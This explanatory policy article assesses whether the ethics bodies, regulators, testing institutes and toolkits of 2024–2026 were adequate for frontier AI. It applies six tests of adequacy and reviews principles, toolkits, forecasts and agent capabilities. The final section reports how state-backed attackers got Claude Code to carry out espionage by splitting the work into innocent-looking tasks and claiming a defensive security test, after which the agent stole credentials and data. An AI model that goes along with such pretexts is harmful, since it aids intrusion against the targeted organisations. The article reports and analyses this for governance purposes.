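# Were digital ethics institutions and tools adequate for frontier AI in 2025?

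## The question asked in December 2024 and how to judge an answer

On 4 December 2024 techUK, a trade association for technology companies in Britain, held its eighth annual Digital Ethics Summit in London. Digital ethics is the study and practice of deciding how people ought to build and use data, software and artificial intelligence (AI), and it includes the bodies and methods that put those decisions into effect. The summit's closing panel had 45 minutes to consider whether the right bodies and methods existed for what AI might bring in 2025. There are now two years of evidence on that question. In that time the most capable AI systems advanced quickly, and regulators, testing institutes, auditors and developers had to deal with the results.

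### The closing panel and its answer

The summit brought together public officials, company staff, academics and civil society groups, with more than 52 speakers according to techUK's *Digital ethics* page. Microsoft was the headline sponsor, and the partners included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British data and AI research bodies. The event had run every year since 2017, and techUK later recalled that one of the questions behind the first summit was what sort of institutions were needed to guide new technology.

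In its 2024 agenda, techUK (2024) asked the closing panel "whether we have the right structures, institutions, and tools" to respond to what lay ahead. The event page, techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2024* (2024), words the question more fully, asking for tools to identify, understand, prepare for and respond to challenges, including questions that nobody had yet raised. This is a stricter standard, since a body can respond well to a problem it did not identify beforehand. Luciano Floridi, founding director of Yale University's Digital Ethics Center, was one of the panellists.

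According to techUK's *Summit Round-Up* (2024), the panel made four points. The first was that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom governed AI in fragmented ways and urgently needed to realign their approaches. The second was that AI might displace 300 million jobs by 2030 (the round-up gives no source for the number), which would require large-scale retraining. The panel also said that discussion of digital ethics had to reach beyond specialists, and that companies had to become more transparent and protect personal data better.

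The round-up contains no direct verdict on whether the structures, institutions and tools were adequate. A call to mend fragmented governance implies some dissatisfaction, but a panellist could support this and still think Britain's own arrangements were adequate. Speakers earlier in the day were blunter. Delegates complained that most ethical frameworks were still too "high level and vague", according to Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2024*, and Melissa Heikkilä, a senior reporter at MIT Technology Review, thought no one could agree on how to do a proper audit. Her complaint is specific enough to check against later events.

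techUK kept asking. In December 2025 the closing panel considered whether the country had the institutions, infrastructure and resources it needed. The answer in techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) is fairly contented: Britain had strong foundations, such as sector laws on privacy and safety and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), although regulation was evolving more slowly than the technology. For the summit of 2 December 2026 the organisers put the question to the whole event. The programme, techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), includes a panel on "Institutions and Instruments" with the task of asking whether mandates are clear, capacity is sufficient and coordination works. By then techUK could list new bodies that it had once called for. It also acknowledged that others had come to an end, possibly leaving gaps.

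### Frontier AI, institutions and tools

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the systems built on them. A model is the trained program, and a product such as ChatGPT is a system built on one or more models. Much of the difficulty comes from frontier AI being general-purpose. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs one task. An inspector of medical scanners knows what a scanner is for, but a model that writes software, answers chemistry questions and operates a web browser has no fixed list of uses, so some hazards emerge only in testing or after release.

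British policy has nevertheless leaned towards regulating AI where people use it. Kanishka Narayan, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer in April 2026 that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach suits a hospital or bank that has its own regulator, but it fits less well when the hazard is in the model before anyone has used it.

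An institution here means a lasting body with a defined role in governing AI. A tool is a repeatable method for examining or constraining an AI system, such as a capability test, a checklist, an audit procedure, or a mark that identifies AI-made content. Four kinds of institution come up often, and their powers differ considerably.

| Body | What it may do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Enforce duties laid down in law, typically by demanding documents, ordering changes or imposing fines | At the edge of the statute that created its powers |
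| Standards body | Publish an agreed specification, for example on how to test or document a system | It cannot make anyone follow the specification unless a law or contract does so |
| Testing institute | Examine a model and report what the model can do | It needs the developer's consent, or a separate legal power, to get the model at all |
| Auditor | Check a developer or a system against stated criteria, and give or withhold a favourable opinion | It sees what its contract or the law lets it see, and cannot stop a client from ignoring the result |

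Auditors and private testers supply assurance, the trade's term for evidence that a system meets stated criteria. The evidence comes from testing, audit or certification and is given to someone other than the developer. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from techUK, uses the term to cover how people measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers it an internationally recognised centre of expertise but says it "is not a regulator", though outsiders easily mistake it for one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for an independent, technical AISI with no regulatory role. The committee's plan is compatible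 with that. It wants a new statutory regulator alongside AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Six tests of adequacy

No statute or standard defines when such an arrangement is adequate, so this reference uses six tests of its own: mandate, access to information, ability to measure, power to act, independence and speed. A body can pass any one of them while failing another.

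A body has a mandate for a task if a law, a charter or a formal appointment assigns it that task. AISI has a mandate for research. According to Narayan's answer, its role is to build an evidence base on risks to inform government decisions. It does not have a mandate to decide how much risk the country should accept.

Access to information means the body can see the model, the developer's test results and the incident records it needs, even when the developer would rather it didn't. According to a notice on Wired-Gov, a Commons committee raised concern in May 2024 at suggestions that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Computer Weekly noted that developers had voluntarily agreed to this testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. If the suggestions were right, AISI had a mandate and specialists but lacked some of the models it needed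 to test.

The third test, ability to measure, concerns the staff, computing power and valid methods needed to produce findings from access. A regulator might have a legal right to inspect a model but no staff who know how to do it. Heikkilä's remark about audits relates to this test, as does the worry of Greg Clark, who chaired the 2024 committee, that British regulators had too few resources compared with the money available to major developers.

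Power to act is the ability to make a developer change, delay, restrict or withdraw a system. Advice does not count, however senior the person who receives it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote as directors of a research organisation inside a government department. They briefed the Prime Minister on growing risks, but he could decide whether to act on their warning.

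Independence depends on who pays the body, who chooses it and who might hire it next. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. The article also covers a possible remedy from an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom: state officials, instead of the companies, could assign evaluations to auditors. Skilled auditors with good access can still lack independence. Public bodies can lack it too, if the government above them is counting on AI for economic growth and would rather hear good news.

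Speed means that the finding and the decision come early enough to change the outcome. The same Californian panel wanted to cut the time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Under the 15-day limit, a company could follow the rules and still wait until day 14 to report an attack that had ended on day 2.

The six tests overlap with the ten gaps in British safeguards that the Commons committee identified in November 2026. Three of the tests closely match the gaps it found in statutory access to models, independent verification and the power to halt deployment. The committee's list also includes liability and redress, which mostly matter after harm has happened and which the six tests only partly cover. The list does not include speed, though the MPs say that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace.

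Several bodies can pass the six tests together, as long as the body that finds a problem can report it to the one that can act on it. But doing well on five tests does not make up for failing the sixth.

### One release, followed through

Suppose a company in Britain plans to release a model in three weeks. Its own testers give the model a command line and a practice computer network, and in some runs it breaks into the network without help. They suspect, but are not sure, that it could do the same to a real business.

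Someone outside the company ought to know. Under present British arrangements, whether anyone does depends on the company, because voluntary cooperation, as the committee points out, guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Suppose the company does report the problem. If the institutions fail the mandate test, the data protection regulator sees no personal data at stake, the competition regulator sees no competition issue, and each assumes that the matter belongs to someone else. If they fail the access test, the right body receives the report, but it gets only a two-page summary, or a copy of the model with its safeguards switched on, which refuses every request the examiners want to try.

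Even if a testing institute gets a full copy of the model, with the safeguards off, and ten days to work on it, its examiners may still fail on ability to measure. They might find nothing because they didn't give the model the software that a real attacker would, and a minister could then be told that the model is safe. An independence failure is harder to spot from outside. A private auditor might confirm the capability but write "moderate concern" where the evidence supported "severe", because the company will choose next year's auditor.

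Suppose instead that the check goes well and the institute concludes that the model is too dangerous to release, but the company disagrees. Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, as the Society for Computers & Law reports from the committee's evidence. If nobody has power to act, the institute states its view and the model goes on sale on schedule. The committee would let a regulator delay or prohibit deployment, and the Californian panel would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Both were still recommendations in November 2026. At the end of that month, the British government was still asking companies to be transparent and offering AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but companies can decline that help.

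The last test is speed. Even if every other test goes well, the order to stop might arrive ten days after release. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off, limiting the exposure to ten days. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone who copied them can keep running it, and no order can recall the copies.

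A company can also choose to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and he announced in the same essay that it would delay pretraining, the first large stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. He also wanted the US government to have authority to halt development of models too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). While it lasts, a voluntary delay protects people as well as a compulsory one. But it is evidence only about the company, because it gives no outside body the power to act. The company decides when the delay ends, and its rivals need not join in. Amodei himself called six weeks very substantial in a race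 where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Harms already known and harms that were foreseeable

An arrangement can be adequate for one harm and useless for another, so the answer depends on which harms count. Known harms are those documented as having happened to people by the time of the 2024 summit, such as deception by synthetic images and voices. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, states that some risks of advanced AI were already harming people and that advances at the frontier made them worse. It also names larger dangers that mostly had not yet happened, including threats to international security and a concentration of unaccountable power.

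Foreseeable harms are those a competent observer could have expected from the public evidence of the time, whether or not they had yet occurred. The warning has to come before the event, so a danger that looks obvious only in hindsight does not count against anyone.

A checklist for detecting bias in recruitment software may work well against a known harm but be irrelevant to an AI agent that escapes from a test environment. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Existing rules can also fail to cover known harms. Panellists at the 2025 summit said that companion AI (chatbots that people use for company) lacked adequate legal coverage despite serious psychological risks.

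It may be unfair to judge institutions on what had not happened yet. Speakers at the 2025 summit cautioned against rushed legislation and preferred measurable outcomes to speculative futures. Rules written for an imagined harm can miss the real one and burden harmless uses. This argument is strongest where a mistake can be corrected, and much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can copy, because a regulator that waits for proof misses the only period in which it could have acted.

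Parts of the industry now accept the language of foreseeability, at least in principle. On 4 December 2026, two years to the day after the summit, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for "foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. They therefore give no regulator a mandate. This reference judges adequacy for both kinds of harm, and holds each body only to what the public evidence showed at the time.

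## Ethics principles, advisory bodies and toolkits, 2017 to 2024

techUK later recalled that at the first Digital Ethics Summit in 2017, people saw digital ethics as the way to keep innovation thoughtful and prevent harm. Over the next seven years, governments, charities and companies set up advisory bodies, published dozens of sets of principles, and produced more than 200 tools for applying them. This work made up much of what the closing panel had to judge in 2024, although a good deal of it predates today's frontier models.

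### Advisory bodies and what became of them

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect people and society. The institute has no legal powers, but its staff can publicly contradict officials who have them. At the 2023 Digital Ethics Summit, John Edwards, the information commissioner, who enforces data protection law, denied there was any regulatory gap. Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the institute, replied that it had found large parts of the British economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2023*. He added that Edwards's office and the equality regulator both had powers to investigate but historically hadn't used them.

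UK ministers announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the November 2017 Budget as an adviser on data and AI, and placed it inside a government department. They intended to establish it in statute but never did, so they could later change it without a vote in Parliament. The centre published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions in 2020 and a plan for a British market in AI assurance in 2021. In September 2023 the government let the centre's outside advisory board lapse, explaining that the members had served fixed terms and that the department could now draw on wider expertise. In February 2024 the department renamed what remained the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which continued some of the centre's work.

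Companies also set up ethics boards. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year. One of them was Luciano Floridi, later a panellist at the 2024 summit. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly over her statements about transgender people. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment. The dispute was about the council's membership, and the council closed before anyone could judge its advice. It would probably have done badly on independence and power to act anyway, because Google had picked the members and had no duty to follow their advice.

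### The principles most documents shared

The number of published principles grew quickly. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The researchers labelled each passage by theme and identified eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

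| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Protection of personal information |

These counts overstate how much the documents agreed. A document that asked developers to test for bias and one that asked for redress for victims would both count under fairness. Documents that favoured transparency differed on what developers should disclose, from source code to investments in AI, and on how to achieve it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits. Private companies mostly suggested technical solutions, which usually don't let an outsider check the company's work as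 an audit does.

The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own. However, Morley, Floridi and colleagues found in *From What to How* (2019) that the principles of a Chinese state-backed academy were remarkably similar to European ones. They still called this consensus fragile, because no law stopped a country or company from switching to more convenient principles.

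### Mittelstadt's argument, premise by premise

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned against celebrating this consensus. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but he argued that principles work in medicine because it has common aims, professional norms, proven methods and enforceable accountability, which AI development lacks.

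Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A private AI developer owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. To the objection that hospitals also have budgets and private firms develop many medicines, Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding the patient's welfare. In Strait's account of ChatGPT at the 2023 summit, OpenAI released it despite concerns among its own staff, and Google and Microsoft then raced each other. This fits the premise that AI developers and the public lack a common aim. But people can be safe without sharing a company's aims. Airlines also serve shareholders, and they follow safety rules because regulators enforce them. The lack of a common aim is therefore a serious problem for voluntary principles but a smaller one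 for law.

Medicine also has a long record of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and some later standards followed atrocities, as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people. AI developers come from many disciplines and usually need no licence, so each team decides for itself what a word like "fair" requires. A bank that wants to treat men and women fairly could approve the same share of loan applicants from each group or apply one income threshold to everybody, but it may be unable to do both if the groups' incomes differ.

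Mittelstadt thinks AI's problems are only partly due to its being a young field whose norms have yet to develop. A doctor often sees what happens to a patient, but developers may never learn whom their system harmed and can rarely trace the harm to one person's decision.

On methods, he argues that agreement on a principle does not justify any particular rule derived from it. Someone has to make and defend a new choice at each step, from "be fair" to a norm for recruitment software to a line in its specification. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for hard cases. AI developers had design methods that brought values into the discussion, but researchers had mostly tried these in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes a partial solution in which internal auditors take the company's declared principles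 as their standard, work out how a system might fail to meet them, and check for those failures before deployment. This makes even a vague principle useful, though the company still writes the standard and employs the people who apply it.

Mittelstadt has the best evidence on accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued by patients and lose the licence to practise, whereas the main professional associations in computing can do little more than expel a member, who can carry on working. He cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

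### Principles that later became law

Defenders of principles reasonably reply that legislators often need an agreed vocabulary before they can write a law. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, recount how this happened with privacy. A statement of fair information practices appeared in the United States in 1973. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, restated it in 1980, and it became the basis of many privacy laws. The statement did not call for privacy regulators, but governments later saw the need for them and added them.

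In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published AI ethics guidelines that turned four principles into seven requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, refers to those guidelines in its preamble. Technical standards are now the means of turning the Act's duties into specifications.

Mittelstadt wrote that a principled approach could count as successful if a unified regulatory framework grew out of it and established clear fiduciary duties to users. The AI Act comes close to meeting this condition because it is a unified framework, although its duties are not fiduciary. He also thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term, which now looks too pessimistic for Europe but about right for Britain.

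The reply doesn't refute his title, because the principles gained force only when legislators added duties and someone to enforce them. For privacy, this also took 22 years, from the American statement to the European directive of 1995. A regulator facing a new model every few months cannot wait that long for its mandate.

### An ethics toolkit, step by step

A toolkit is a packaged set of aids for applying ethics at work, such as software, worksheets, question lists or playing cards. Morley and colleagues matched existing tools to seven stages of development. Their worked example follows the principle of avoiding harm, mainly through privacy.

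Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss appointments. At the business-case stage, its team reads the seven principles of "privacy by design", one of which makes privacy the default setting, and decides that it does not need full medical records. At the design stage, the team works through a privacy impact assessment, a step-by-step procedure for identifying privacy risks and choosing controls, and might notice that age and postcode together could identify someone. When it obtains the data, it runs a data minimiser, a program that removes whatever the model does not need.

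At the building stage, the team trains the model to resist inputs designed to fool it. The testing tool in the example checks that an autonomous agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, which makes sense for a robot but is of little use to an appointments team. Before launch, the hospital answers a list of questions from the AI Now Institute, an American research body, about accountability and potential harm. After launch, a privacy audit checks whether staff still use the data only for its original purpose and delete it on time.

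The hospital ends up with a file of completed documents and exposes less data if the minimiser works. But it had to assemble the sequence itself from the work of seven groups. The developer of a general-purpose model couldn't complete the business-case stage in the same way, because such a model has no fixed list of uses. Capability tests deal with that problem more directly, because they measure what a model can do regardless of its purpose.

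### What the reviews found

Morley and colleagues began with more than 1,000 search results and reviewed 425 sources. They found the most tools for explainability at the testing stage, and very few tools for deployment. One likely reason for the focus on explainability is that explaining an output looks like a problem mathematics can solve. Many of the tools were statistical methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The researchers doubted that these methods give ordinary people a meaningful explanation.

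They also describe how a technically correct explanation can mislead. A mortgage lender whose model rejects a woman because of her sex could tell her that a much higher income would have secured the loan. This could be true and still hide the reason for the rejection. Most tools also came with little help on how to use them. The search excluded tools for single industries and missed those that companies kept private, so better tools may have existed.

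In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined whether toolkits suited the workplaces where people would use them. From 57 candidates, they chose 27 for close reading, seeking variety and some sign of use. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. Many toolkits told developers to consult affected communities, but none explained exactly how. Toolkit designers often assumed that a data scientist or a small team could change key features of a product, although earlier research had found that pressure to ship quickly discouraged staff from raising concerns. An engineer might find a bias with such a toolkit but get no help from it when her manager wants to launch anyway. Wong and colleagues studied the documents and did not observe teams at work, and because they chose the sample for variety, it cannot show how common each fault is.

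A tool can also measure the wrong thing. Kaye and Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed tools that governments and international organisations had published or promoted. More than 38% of these mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars had shown to be problematic for judging AI systems. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the sample as 18 tools, so the percentage represents seven tools. Because a mention was enough to count, the figure is weak evidence of damage, but better evidence that public bodies were recommending methods without checking them.

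A toolkit can go wrong by using a measure outside the setting it was designed for. Audit-AI, one of the toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied, takes its definition of discrimination from 1978 US employment guidelines, and its makers do not ask whether that definition applies elsewhere. Independence was also a problem. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the tools and techniques while also building many of the systems that people would use them to measure.

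For the largest of these reviews, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from 1,313 papers and kept 226 tools that gave concrete guidance to identifiable people. Only about 82 of these (36.3%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked usability or effectiveness. Hypothetical case studies counted as evidence, so the share with evidence from real use is probably smaller. However, the researchers looked for checks made before publication and could have missed later ones. They also found few tools for company leaders, end users or affected communities, and warned that unvalidated tools can create a false sense of assurance.

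None of these reviews compared teams that used a tool with similar teams that did not, so they do not show how much harm the tools prevent. Researchers have begun to study how governments use such tools. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) covers Canada, Chile and Singapore. Chile has a template for buying AI systems, but according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools*, officials were unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against the risk of discrimination. The template included discrimination, but officials still had to decide how much public money a lower risk was worth.

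### Opinion at the 2024 summit

In 2019, Morley and colleagues called for a move from the "what" of ethics to the "how". Speakers repeated the call at the 2023 summit and again in 2024. Leanne Allen, head of AI at the consultancy KPMG in the UK, told the 2024 event that the principles had lasted, in that nobody was adding new ones, but that they remained hard to apply. Her example was explainability, which is settled as a principle, but Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that it is "fundamentally difficult" to explain what generative AI models produce. She also noted that most organisations buy their AI and have to rely on the supplier's contract for assurance that it meets ethical standards.

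Heikkilä's complaint that nobody could agree on how to do a proper audit also applied to bias evaluations. She said each company had its own definitions, and a lack of meaningful transparency was holding back common ones. Two companies could therefore both report passing a bias test after running different tests. The reviews of toolkits support her on this. Alice Schoenauer Sebag, of the AI developer Cohere, was more hopeful. She pointed to an industry group building a shared classification of risks as the basis for common tests, and said conversations with customers were becoming more concrete.

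Other delegates thought better tools would still miss much of the problem. They described AI as socio-technical, meaning a system and the society around it shape each other, so nobody can judge the system by its code alone. A company could remove every measurable bias from a model and still control the computing power that a country's hospitals depend on. Heikkilä expected power, data and computing capacity to become even more concentrated in a few firms and countries. Andrew Pakes, the MP for Peterborough, compared his constituency, which has some of the country's highest child poverty, with Cambridge, an innovation hub 40 minutes away. Mittelstadt had similarly objected in 2019 that treating ethical problems as design flaws keeps them out of democratic decision-making.

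The critique is persuasive about the limits of toolkits, since a checklist cannot redistribute computing power, but it gives less guidance on who should act. Some speakers wanted governments to build their own technical capacity, and others wanted the public involved from the start. At the 2023 summit, a member of a citizens' panel had suggested placing a team of ordinary people inside AISI. These proposals would take years to carry out. In the meantime, the hospital's data minimiser would protect patients regardless of who owned the servers.

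Some who took the wider view were also skeptical of the new attention to frontier AI. Computer Weekly reported that in 2023 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, questioned the focus on existential threats when bias and misinformation were already visible. Camille Ford of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, warned against concentrating on technical mitigations for risks that did not yet exist. These priorities were better suited to addressing known harms than preparing for foreseeable ones.

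## What was expected of frontier AI in 2025 and what happened

Focusing on known harms made most sense if the technology was about to stabilise, and in December 2024 many people at the summit thought it was. Computer Weekly reported that delegates expected 2025 to be the "year of diffusion". They thought that, after a year without major technical advances, organisations would put existing AI into everyday use. Sixteen days later, OpenAI announced a much stronger model.

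### Expectations at the end of 2024

Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the summit that after a year of hype and safety concerns, attention would move to return on investment, and that AI agents could bring businesses real productivity gains. techUK's round-up also predicted a shift towards smaller, more efficient models. A panel on synthetic media agreed that teaching people to spot fakes would not be enough once nobody could tell fake material from genuine. The closing panel expected large job losses by 2030.

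Doubts about technical progress were common elsewhere too. AI Digest (2025), which surveys forecasters about AI, recalls much discussion at the time of whether scaling was "hitting a wall". Scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power, had produced most of the earlier gains.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives a more cautious view. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the 96 experts who wrote it, and their evidence cutoff was 5 December 2024, the day after the summit. They thought progress over the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". That range was honest but gave regulators little to plan with. However, the experts noted that models had reached expert level in some tests of science and programming because developers let them do more computation on each problem. Some evidence against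 a quiet year was therefore already available when the delegates met.

The experts used the term "evidence dilemma" for a government's choice between acting early and waiting for proof. To show how fast a risk can emerge, they cited cheating with AI in education, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

### How a forecasting survey fared

AI Digest's survey collected forecasts for 2025 from a group of informed people, which can be scored against what happened. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so one might expect them to overestimate progress.

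| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
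| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted progress in mathematics well and in software fairly well, but they underestimated hacking scores by 20 percentage points. Some had reasoned that high scores would attract scrutiny, so developers would avoid publishing them. The forecasters underestimated revenue by even more, only partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling that many assumed would have produced at most $19 billion.

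OpenAI's announcement came while the survey was open, so later respondents had an advantage. But a participant writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence had registered forecasts a week before the announcement, and these were also somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue. At least one person therefore predicted rapid progress without that news.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of its own models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, probably met the standard for "high", which includes meaningful help for people with only basic training. But OpenAI first applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out such help, so a higher rating can reflect a company's caution as well as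 a model's ability. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its ratings in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast for it. A regulator that relied on the company's scale would also have had no persuasion rating to use.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the model's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%, while o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the jump surprising. In a note added to the international report before publication, Bengio wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a result out of reach.

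o3 was a reasoning model, which generates a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct solutions, and then let them spend more computation on each question. This was a second route to better performance at a time when people were arguing about whether the first was exhausted. It was expensive, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that Bengio cited as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

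The December result calls for some caution. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and it released a different version in April 2025. In an October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also cite research in which rewording the questions cut reasoning models' scores by up to 65%. Even so, several models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so the improvement went well beyond one set of puzzles.

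### Agents and the time horizon

Reasoning also made agents better at long tasks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Its researchers define a task's length as the time they estimate a skilled person would take, then run the model on all the tasks and calculate its time horizon from the results.

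METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released that November (METR, 2026). The horizon therefore doubled about every four months. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but even a 20% reduction would leave Opus 4.5 above four hours.

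METR has had to explain that a horizon of 320 minutes does not mean the model can work unattended for that long. The horizon is also a poor guide to reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimate for the model was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The estimates are also highly uncertain because few of the tasks are long. In the January table, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the central estimate.

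Walker's hope for agents was premature for most offices in 2025, but at least plausible for programmers. Agents were still unreliable at office work. Bengio and colleagues report that the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic customer-service simulation and 30% in a simulated software firm. Programming was further ahead, and 51% of professional developers in one large survey used AI tools daily, but the effect on their productivity was unclear. Developers in large company trials completed 26% more tasks with AI, while 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer with it.

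These figures are all out of date. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure used to track progress through 2025 had nearly reached its limit. By that summer, agents had broken into real organisations during developers' own tests.

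### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers also used agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company is highly confident was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's human operators chose roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They then built a system to attack these targets using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

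Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, so the attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. Claude surveyed each target's systems, identified the most valuable databases, and wrote code to exploit weaknesses. It then collected passwords, copied private data, and documented the results for the next stage. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes made up credentials or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

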